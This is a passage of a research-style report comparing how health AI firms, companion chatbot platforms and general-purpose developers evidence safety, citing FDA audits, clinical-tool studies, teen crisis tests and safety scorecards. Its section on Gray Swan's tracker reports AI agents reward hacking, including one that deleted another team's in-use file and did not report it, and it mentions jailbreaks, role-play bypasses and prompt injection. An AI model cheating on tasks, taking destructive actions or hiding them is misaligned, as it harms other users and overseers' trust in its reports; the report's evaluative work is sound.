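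Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed recent audit of the public record, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. They read the summaries of all 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 668 of them through 510(k), and looked up each device in the FDA's databases of adverse events and recalls.

| What the public record includes | Devices (of 691) | Share |
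|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
| Demographics of the people studied | 31 | 4.5% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 195 | 28.2% |
| Results for separate groups, such as by sex or age | 60 | 8.7% |
| Data from a randomised trial | 6 | 0.9% |
| Patient outcomes, such as survival | 3 | 0.4% |
| At least one adverse event, from the FDA's database | 36 | 5.2% |

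Where companies gave a sample size, the median was 300. The "safety assessment" row is weaker evidence of safety than its label suggests, because some of these assessments mainly covered electrical safety or checks that the software ran correctly. Companies whose devices the FDA cleared from 2021 onwards were more likely than those with earlier clearances to report results for separate groups (19.3% against 2.5%), but much less likely to report a safety assessment (13.4% against 36.8%).

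Adverse event reports are hard to interpret. The FDA's database held 489 reports about the 36 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. Having no reports is weak evidence of safety, because when software misses a tumour, the doctor may never find out or may not blame the software. Recall counts are hard to compare because a company that sells whole scanners has more things to recall than one that sells only an algorithm. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of 40 devices, including 27 of a single device. Most of the recalls concerned software, but others concerned a weak battery, a noisy scanner and grease that left marks on images.

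Other audits also find limited clinical evidence. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Siontis and colleagues examined 903 devices. According to a summary by RAPS (2025), a professional body for regulatory specialists, companies reported a clinical performance study for 55.9% of the devices and stated that almost a quarter had none. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every device on the FDA's list in December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, three of which had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

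The count of 34 is probably too low, because Abulibdeh and colleagues took trial registrations from the FDA's summary pages and could have missed trials that began after clearance. They also acknowledge that missing public evidence doesn't prove weak oversight, since the FDA monitors devices in ways the public can't see. A short summary is therefore good evidence of poor evaluation transparency but only weak evidence of low safety investment.

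Clinical testing seems to be associated with fewer recalls of AI devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, according to MedTech Dive. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found that devices without prospective validation, meaning a test on new patients rather than old records, were more likely to be recalled, according to Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance*. Neither study shows that testing prevents recalls, since the tested devices may differ in other ways. Clinical testing is still a useful indicator for comparing AI developers, because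 few of the other indicators have any demonstrated link to what happens after release.

### Hippocratic AI

Hippocratic AI sells voice agents that call patients for follow-up, education and administrative tasks. Its *Built For Trust* states that the agents do not diagnose or prescribe, and that they transfer calls to a human nurse when necessary. These limits probably make the product safer, and they also make it less likely to count as a medical device.

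Hippocratic AI's main evidence is a validation study in which 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians tested four successive versions of its agent in over 307,000 calls. Possible errors went through three levels of review. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) presents the study as an alternative to benchmarks. Bhimani is the company's chief medical officer, and its chief executive said in a company statement that Hippocratic AI hired the clinicians.

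This is a substantial safety investment. The calls average about 49 per clinician. If each took 15 minutes including grading, which is a guess, the clinicians spent about 77,000 hours on them, or 37 years of full-time work for one person.

The results are harder to judge. Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* reports that a later version, Polaris 6.0, gave correct advice 99.90% of the time and wrong but harmless advice 0.10% of the time, with a rate of 0.00% for every level of harm from minor to death. The company has run more than 775,000 test calls in total. Even if all of them had tested Polaris 6.0 and none had caused severe harm, the true rate of severe harm could still be about one in 260,000. Hippocratic AI also claims more than 200 million live patient interactions. At that rate, 200 million calls could include almost 800 cases of severe harm, although an "interaction"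 may be much less than a whole call.

Test calls also involve no real patient, so a clinician has to judge how the advice would have affected one. Some failures may appear only with real patients, who may be confused, hard of hearing or reluctant to mention a symptom. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a later paper on the system, reports that signals from more than 115 million live interactions revealed kinds of failure that curated data had missed.

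Hippocratic AI doesn't appear to have published a randomised comparison of its agent's calls with calls from human nurses, or a replication of its tests by an outside group. The most useful missing number is how often the agent failed to pass a live call to a nurse when it should have, which the company has the recordings to estimate.

### OpenEvidence

Use of OpenEvidence has grown much faster than the research on it. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the product's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The study did not measure whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for the company, according to a French-language summary, *OpenEvidence* (2026). The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found only 11 evaluations of the product by January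 2026. OpenEvidence performed best on questions that clinical guidelines answer, and less consistently on complex cases.

OpenEvidence's citations are mostly real. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked 4,979 of them and confirmed none as fabricated. They didn't test whether the references supported the answers, which matters more to a patient because an answer with real citations can still give a wrong dose. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes dosing errors found by independent testers at the school.

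Two studies in June 2026 compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published one in Nature Medicine. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The other study is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

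| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real questions | An organisation's ChatGPT system | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Doctors who judged | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method | Score each answer separately | Choose the better of two answers |
| Preferred | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

Each product did better on questions from its own platform. Both results could be right, because doctors may ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different kinds of questions, and each company has a strong incentive to tune its product for the questions its users ask.

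Each study also has a possible conflict of interest. OpenEvidence said the NYU researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that their study appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the researchers had properly disclosed their relevant interests, and he stood by the results. For the other study, OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with the company, and they limited its influence by fixing their analysis in advance, hiding the products' names and publishing the data.

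The doctors in Feng and colleagues' study may still not be typical. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 34 percentage points among doctors with an account and by 23 points among those without one. The lead among non-users is more convincing. Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5 came last overall, but its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, and its deficit on accuracy disappeared when it gave the longer answer.

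Feng and colleagues asked which answer was more accurate, useful, complete, well sourced and easy to verify, but not whether either could hurt someone. An answer can win that comparison and still be dangerous, so the study doesn't show how often the advice was harmful. They also reported that the OpenEvidence release they tested had no version number. OpenEvidence updates the product continuously, so a doctor today can't tell whether the June results apply to the current version. General-purpose developers, by contrast, attach most of their test results to a named model.

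None of this research shows what happens to patients. iatroX's *OpenEvidence's PRECISE Trial* describes a randomised trial in which doctors solve written cases in a session of about 90 minutes, using either OpenEvidence or GPT-4. The results were still pending when iatroX wrote about it. The trial will test doctors' reasoning more fairly than a benchmark would, but it involves no patients, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

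### Woebot

Woebot was a mental-health chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, mostly through replies people had written in advance. The best-known evidence for it is a randomised trial that Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile published in 2017. They assigned 70 people aged 18 to 28 to either the chatbot or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more in the Woebot group.

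This study was better designed than anything described above for Hippocratic AI or OpenEvidence, because it had a control group and measured how people felt rather than what a clinician thought of the software's replies. But Darcy had founded the company, and the study was tiny. About 35 people used the chatbot for two weeks, which gave little chance of observing how it handled a suicidal crisis and no chance of observing long-term dependence. The results also don't carry over to newer apps that generate their replies, because those can give advice that no clinician has read.

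Woebot later sought FDA authorisation to offer a version of its product as a treatment. It closed its app in June 2025. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the closure was largely due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and that the agency had not worked out how to regulate products built on large language models. As a founder, Darcy has reason to blame the regulator instead of the business, but competitors that called their products wellness products didn't have to pay for this process, and some of those products are still on sale.

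### HealthBench and what OpenAI added to it

General-purpose developers also publish health evaluations. OpenAI, whose evaluations are the best known, released HealthBench in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) says that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build the benchmark's 5,000 realistic conversations, and that physicians wrote a separate marking scheme for each. According to The Decoder, the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages.

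Each marking scheme lists things a reply should or shouldn't do, with points for each. Another AI model marks which items apply to the reply. The reply's score is the points earned minus any penalties, divided by the maximum available. The benchmark's overall score is the average across conversations.

Suppose a user describes a possible heart attack. A hypothetical marking scheme might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for using plain language. A reply that only told the user to call an ambulance would score 10 out of 20. A reply that asked good questions in plain language but never mentioned an ambulance would get the same score, even though it would be less likely to save the user's life. HealthBench therefore measures the general quality of answers better than it measures safety.

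A model's average score also doesn't show how bad a single answer can be. TechRound reports that when OpenAI put the same question to a model 16 times, the worst answer could score a third below the average. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, since most patients ask a question only once and could get one of the worse answers.

Using an AI model to mark answers is another weakness. In Oermann and colleagues' study, a panel of AI models gave the best general-purpose model 88.0% on HealthBench and OpenEvidence 62.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. When Feng and colleagues had doctors compare answers to HealthBench questions, the doctors preferred OpenEvidence. The two studies used different versions of the products, so the marking may not explain the whole reversal. But when Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 judge the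 answers, it strongly favored its own.

In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. According to *HealthBench Professional*, the test has three parts (advice on care, writing and documentation, and medical research), and at least three physicians settled the marking scheme for each example. OpenAI deliberately chose examples that were difficult for its current models, so the score, like those from its mental-health tests, does not show how often the models fail in ordinary use. This keeps the test useful as models improve, but may make OpenAI's models look worse than competitors' models that fail on different examples.

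OpenAI's newest evaluation is closer to clinical work. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that physicians reviewed GPT-6 Astra's work on 325 simulated tasks from an electronic health record inbox, such as drafting instructions about a child's painkillers for a clinician to approve. They rated 99% of the work clinically safe, which means two to four tasks were rated unsafe if each was rated once. At a hospital with 1,000 such tasks a day, a 1% unsafe rate would produce about ten unsafe drafts, which clinicians would have to catch. OpenAI ran the model at its maximum reasoning effort, which customers may not always pay for.

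OpenAI's health evidence has many of the same faults as Hippocratic AI's. OpenAI designed these tests itself, and they don't measure patient outcomes. But it published HealthBench for anyone to use, which let two outside groups run it on OpenEvidence.

### Whether regulation makes health companies more careful

Viz.ai's stroke software faces stricter regulation than most of what OpenAI and Character.AI sell. The FDA could have kept it off the market, the company must report serious malfunctions, and anyone can search for recalls.

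But none of the three products described above appears to have had FDA clearance. Their makers may still be careful. For example, Hippocratic AI paid for hundreds of thousands of test calls that no regulator seems to have required. It may have done so because hospitals would not buy an untested agent, in which case its customers deserve more credit for the testing than the FDA does.

Regulation can discourage companies from gathering good evidence. A company can avoid expensive studies by marketing its chatbot for stress instead of depression, even though many of the same people will use it. The January 2026 guidance gives companies somewhat more room to do this.

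Regulated companies aren't the most open either. More than half of the device summaries that Lin and colleagues read gave no sample size, while OpenAI's system cards give the number of questions in many tests and report some embarrassing results. The FDA may have seen much better evidence in private. A hospital or patient choosing a product learns little from the company's label as a "health" firm. They learn more by checking whether the FDA has cleared that exact product, and for what use, since clearance to flag strokes on a scan is no evidence about the company's other products.

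## What outsiders find when they test the products

Companies test their own products in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. Outside testers can put the same questions to all of them. In two such comparisons, general-purpose assistants did much better than companion products. Products sold for health ranged from very good to very bad. Products of the same kind also differed widely. On one test of cheating, the scores of two Google models were further apart than those of the best models from OpenAI and SpaceXSI.

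### Sixteen platforms for AI characters

AI character platforms let users write characters and publish them for others to chat with. Wei, Zhang and Tyson, in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested 16 popular platforms, including Character.AI, Chub AI and Talkie. They presented the study at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. They left out Replika because it gives each user a single private companion, so the results don't cover every type of companion app.

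The questions came from SALAD-Bench, a public benchmark that sorts harmful requests into 16 categories, such as fraud, illegal activities and adult content. Wei and colleagues used 5,000 of its harder questions. On each platform, they picked the 100 most popular characters and another 100 at random, and asked each character 50 questions, so each group of 100 covered all 5,000. An automated judge rated every answer from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or more counted as unsafe. For comparison, they put the questions to ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

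The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, against 17.7% for the general-purpose models. Even LoveScape, the safest platform, gave unsafe answers to just under 39% of the questions, while every general-purpose model stayed below 25%. Joyland did worst, at about 80%. That is about 41 percentage points above LoveScape, a gap not much smaller than the 47 points between the two group averages. Each platform answered about 10,000 questions, so chance can't explain much of these differences.

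Despite the platforms' filters, characters that were not supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers to an average of 46% of the questions about it. The most popular characters were less safe than randomly selected ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make popular characters less appealing. If so, a platform that tightened its rules would lose revenue.

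The comparison is imperfect because the general-purpose models answered as themselves while the platforms' models answered in character. Role-play is a well-known way to get a model to ignore its training, and villains are expected to say some unsafe things. Wei and colleagues found that characters who were criminals or sex workers scored well above their platform's average for unsafe answers, and they accept that fiction needs some bad characters. GPT-4o might have done much worse than 17.7% if it had been playing a gangster. Still, a platform decides whether its criminal characters can give usable advice on fraud, and users get that advice even if the model gives it only because it is in character.

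The study also relied on one benchmark and started a new chat for every question. Companion users talk for hours, and none of the 16 categories covers emotional dependence, so the 65.1% figure is a poor measure of the harm that critics of companions worry about most. The general-purpose models it tested are now several generations old.

### Twenty-five chatbots and three teenage emergencies

A smaller study, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025, in the medical journal JAMA Network Open), came closer to those worries. It tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants, all heavily visited, and excluded chatbots with pornographic content or made specifically for mental health.

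One researcher posed as a teenager in three situations: having suicidal thoughts, having been sexually assaulted, and using drugs or alcohol. The researcher had one conversation about each situation with each chatbot, 75 in total. Two paediatricians then scored the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. The researchers also read each company's public policies.

| | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
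|---|---|---|
| Published a policy on self-harm content | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Responded appropriately | 10 of 45 (22.2%) | 25 of 30 (83.3%) |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 27 of 30 (90.0%) |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 5 of 45 (11.1%) | 22 of 30 (73.3%) |
| Responded with empathy (top score) | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 28 of 30 (93.3%) |

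The companions were less likely to be empathetic, which is the most surprising result because companion firms market their products as warm. The companions were also less likely to be easy to understand. Some may have stayed in character when a real friend would have stopped pretending.

Brewster and colleagues' statistical tests treated the conversations as independent, although three came from each chatbot. This probably makes the results look more certain than they are, but counting chatbots instead of conversations still shows a gap in referrals. The general assistants' 22 referrals must have come from at least eight of the 10 assistants, while the companions' five came from at most five of the 15.

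The study can't rank individual chatbots, because one conversation per situation is too few. One tester typed all the prompts, and the paediatricians may sometimes have recognised a companion chatbot from its style. The results date from the first half of 2025, before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s and before OpenAI published its improved results on conversations about suicide.

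Results in tests like this depend heavily on wording. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, describes tests in which most chatbots offered crisis resources to simulated teenagers, and newer versions handled explicit statements about suicide much better than older ones. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, the chatbot it tested gave harmful content 44% of the time, including a step-by-step suicide plan. A company could truthfully report good results on explicit statements even if its chatbot fails many teenagers who hint, or who ask for something dangerous without mentioning suicide.

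### Apps sold for mental health

Common Sense Media's tests suggest that whether a teenager in distress should use an app made for mental health depends heavily on the app. The organisation has assessed all three kinds of product with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, most recently in *AI Mental Health Apps*.

| Product | Kind | Risk rating for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Nomi, Replika | Companion apps | Unacceptable (April 2025) |
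| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI | General-purpose assistants | Unacceptable for mental-health support (November 2025) |
| Wysa's consumer app | Mental-health app | Unacceptable (2026) |
| Alongside | Mental-health app used through schools | Low (2026) |
| Sonar | Mental-health service used through schools | Minimal (2026) |

The companion ratings come from Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025). Its testers easily got the companions to engage in sexual exchanges and give dangerous advice, and easily bypassed the protections Character.AI had built for teenagers. The companions also routinely claimed to be real and have feelings, despite disclaimers.

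Between January and April 2026, researchers posing as children aged 8 to 15 exchanged over 3,100 messages with five mental-health apps, covering 13 conditions from everyday anxiety to psychosis. Wysa's app played adult sexual games with a supposed 13-year-old, praised purging and rapid weight loss, and let a user leave its suicide pathway by denying the problem once. The researchers did not test Wysa's separate product for schools and health services.

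Two of the five apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the assessment. They had reported more than 3 million users between them, and Common Sense Media found no notice or referral to other care. Youper disappeared shortly after the researchers sent the companies their preliminary findings, though the timing might be a coincidence. A sudden closure affects the safety of people who rely on a product, and testing the product's answers would not reveal that risk.

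Alongside and Sonar did better mainly because they involve people. At Sonar, human coaches write to the students, and the AI only suggests replies and flags concerns. When researchers simulated a crisis, a staff member phoned the child's emergency contact within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Alongside's chatbot does talk to students, but it alerts school staff when it detects a serious risk, and it stops the chat for anyone who sends more than 60 messages in three hours. Even so, Alongside's software labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None".

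One health-branded app got the same rating as ChatGPT, and two got much better ones. The good ratings are evidence about a service with staff on call, not about health companies' models. General-purpose developers could not easily copy Sonar, because they have no school or guardian to phone for most of their users. That is a reason to be cautious about using their chatbots in a crisis, but not evidence that they spend less on safety.

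These assessments are better at finding failures than at measuring how common they are. The 3,100 exchanges average about 48 per condition per app, and the published findings give few failure rates. The top risk rating covers everything from Claude to Character.AI, so it can't show which of them is safer. Common Sense Media campaigns for laws on companions, which gives it a reason to publicise bad results. But it gave two products good ratings, and Brewster and colleagues, using blinded doctors, also found serious failures in companions.

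### Clinical tools against general-purpose models

The two large 2026 comparisons of software that answers doctors' questions contradict each other. Eric Oermann's group at NYU Langone found that general-purpose models beat OpenEvidence, and Feng and colleagues found the reverse.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the work by Oermann's group, noted that companies often present clinical tools as safer or more reliable. The version in *Nature Medicine* tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant from the publisher of a widely used medical reference. On questions from medical licensing exams, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER. On HealthBench, the general-purpose models scored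 between 77.0% and 88.0%, and the two clinical tools scored just over 60%.

Both benchmarks are public, so the general-purpose models may have been trained on the questions and answers. Spichak reports that peer reviewers raised this problem and the group responded by adding 100 real questions from doctors. Three doctors judged each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and avoidance of harm, without knowing which product had produced it, and the general-purpose models again did better. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer found "fundamental flaws" in the design of the original manuscript, which did not yet include those questions, but acknowledged that the basic finding about benchmarks "may be directionally correct".

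The vendors also objected. UpToDate said the sample was limited and impossible to reproduce, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for judging answers. The reproduction complaint seems fair, since the researchers published their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. It also suggested that the researchers were reacting to being refused access to its system, which can be true only if the refusal came before they submitted the paper on 1 December 2025.

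Feng and colleagues had doctors choose one answer from each pair. The table shows each product's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, when doctors saw the answers without citations.

| | Accuracy | Usefulness for care |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +25 | +30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −2 | −14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21 | −19 |

The accuracy gap between GPT-5.5 and the other two general-purpose models is about 20 points, not much smaller than OpenEvidence's lead over them. Some of this gap reflects GPT-5.5's shorter answers. In direct comparisons on accuracy, the doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and about 40% were ties.

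Adam Rodman, a doctor at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model. If other doctors do the same, that would help explain why each product did better on questions from its own platform. In that case, a hospital would learn more by testing both products on its own doctors' questions than by deciding which study to believe.

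### Two Google models on the same test

Tests of general-purpose models are moving from what a chatbot says to what an AI agent does. Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public tracker of its own safety tests in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that earns credit without doing the job properly. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

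The test has 25 scenarios and covers 20 models. The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
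| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXSI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The 55-point gap between them is larger than the 50-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Google DeepMind would rank third of these four developers, close behind Anthropic, if judged by Neon, but last if judged by Flash. Anthropic's models vary less, but the 10-point gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is still three times the gap between Anthropic's best result and OpenAI's.

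Some of this variation probably reflects progress over time. Flash belongs to an earlier generation than Neon, and Opus 5 came before Opus 5.5. That progress doesn't help customers who still use an older model, perhaps because it is cheaper or because nobody has updated the software that calls it.

Small differences in the table mean little. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Opus 5.5. Faisal gives Opus 5.5 a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Neon's score. The gap between Neon and Flash equals almost 14 whole scenarios, so it is very unlikely to be noise.

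The ranking also changes with the hazard tested. In another of Gray Swan's tests, jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded on 1.4% of single attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. But Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. A customer whose agent will read emails from strangers might reasonably prefer a model that resists these attacks, even if it ranked eighth for cheating.

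Gray Swan writes its own tests and keeps the questions private, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from examining all of them. The company says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it might lose a customer if it publishes a bad result.

A second tester would help, but two cheating rates are comparable only if the testers define cheating the same way. In its own 2026 study, UK AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside a task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Gray Swan's definition also includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal's purpose, which the rules might not mention. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because that monitor could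 miss cases.

Safety can vary just as much between characters in one companion app. Safe Space Alliance's *Conversational AI Agent Safety Rating (CAASR) Report 2025* (2025) scored companions and general assistants on 20 measures, including violence, misinformation and privacy. Kindroid, a companion app, scored 54% with a character called "The self-aware AI" and 25% with "The rebellious maverick". That 29-point difference is larger than the one between the best and worst general-purpose assistants, DeepSeek (57%) and Grok (32%). Adult companions averaged 39% and general-purpose assistants 47%, a much smaller gap than Wei and colleagues or Brewster and colleagues found. Companions for children averaged 60%, which suggests that a firm can make a companion safer than most general assistants if it designs it for safety.

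### Whether companies that publish more do better in tests

Across all three kinds of developer, there is some evidence that those that publish more about their safety tests have safer products. General-purpose developers publish much more than companion-app firms, and their products gave safer answers in the two comparisons above with the largest differences. But general-purpose developers also have more money and staff, and most of their products aren't designed to flirt or play villains. Any of these could explain the better results, so comparisons within one kind of developer are more informative.

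Among large American general-purpose developers, those that publish more about their models mostly have lower cheating rates. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of the fullest system cards and have the lowest cheating rates. SpaceXSI's card was the thinnest, and Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs. Google DeepMind falls in between on publication. It also falls in between on cheating if Neon represents it, but with Flash it does worse than SpaceXSI. With only four companies, that one choice determines whether the pattern holds.

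Other tests of general-purpose models point the other way. In Wei and colleagues' study, Alibaba's two Qwen models gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek did best of the general-purpose assistants that Safe Space Alliance tested. But the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had published anything about its flagship model's potential for catastrophic misuse. These test results don't refute the pattern either, because they concern older models and a company could train its chatbot to refuse rude or illegal requests without testing whether it helps with bioweapons.

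The evidence on companion-app firms is even thinner. Character.AI has published more about its protections than its competitors have, and it reported far more trust and safety staff than Chub AI did. In Wei and colleagues' test, Character.AI was among the safer platforms and Chub AI was among the less safe. But Chai, which published a safety paper in 2023, was one of two products that Safe Space Alliance singled out for encouraging self-harm or suicide. Common Sense Media gave Character.AI the same rating as Nomi and Replika.

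For mental-health apps, good ratings for transparency and safety do go together. Common Sense Media rated Alongside and Sonar low-risk on transparency and accountability, and Wysa unacceptable. However, this comparison covers only three products, and the same evaluators made both judgements. A tester who has seen an app praise purging may rate its disclosures more harshly as a result.

Brewster and colleagues offer the best test of whether a published policy is enough. Seven of their 15 companions had a policy on self-harm, and those seven account for 21 of the 45 companion conversations. Companions responded appropriately in only 10 of the 45. Even if all 10 responses came from companions with a policy, those companions responded appropriately only 48% of the time, compared with 83% for the general assistants, all of which had a policy. Companions with a policy gave referrals at most 24%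 of the time, compared with 73% for the general assistants. Having a policy therefore can't account for the gap between companions and general assistants. Companions with a policy may still have done better than those without one, but the published totals don't show whether they did.

A real correlation would also not show what caused it. Publishing might make a company more careful because outsiders can criticise its tests. But a company whose product does well has more reason to publish, and a rich company can afford both good tests and long reports. A researcher would need about 30 companies to reliably detect even a fairly strong correlation (0.5), and only 12 published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It may be more practical to compare models from the same developer. Gray Swan has reports on 78 models, so a researcher could check whether those released with fuller system cards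 cheat less than the same company's other models. This would at least rule out differences in wealth between companies as the explanation.

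## How expert scorecards turn evidence into grades

Several groups now combine evidence of this kind into scores for general-purpose developers. Three score companies individually, and all three rank Anthropic first and xAI (now SpaceXSI) last among the five developers they all cover. But these three scorecards include very little about how much money or staff a company devotes to safety, and none currently scores a companion-app or health AI company.

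### The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It chose nine companies using a ranking from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the Institute kept it for one more edition.

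The Institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey until 3 June 2026. They wrote up their findings in grading sheets for six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

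Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Most are academics, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise. For each domain, a reviewer decided how much each indicator should count and gave the company a single letter grade. One reviewer could give a lawsuit over a death more weight than four good benchmark results, and another could give it less.

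An A from a reviewer is worth 4.0 and a B 3.0, and a plus or minus changes the value by about 0.3. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. If three reviewers gave a company a B, a C+ and a C for governance, it would score 2.43 in that domain, which counts for a sixth of its overall score. The safety frameworks domain, with four indicators, therefore counts as much as the information sharing domain, with ten.

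The table also includes two earlier editions. The oldest scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Grade, winter 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | C+ | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | D | 1.32 | D+ |
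| Z.ai | 0.62 | D | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not included | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | D | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not included | Not included | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades are less informative than the numerical scores because the Institute seems to round down. OpenAI's 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, although the Institute's text gives it a C+ in one place. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C since winter could therefore reflect a loss of as little as 0.02 points. xAI lost at least 0.35 points and fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

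DeepSeek's score has moved the most, from 0.37 in summer 2025 to at least 1.0 that winter, then down to 0.47 the next summer. Its safety work is unlikely to have improved that much and then worsened again within a year. Between the winter and summer editions, the panel gained a member and the index gained two indicators. Reviewers may also have changed how much credit they gave for operating under Chinese law. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that China's binding rules on content labels and incident reports gave its companies "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators.

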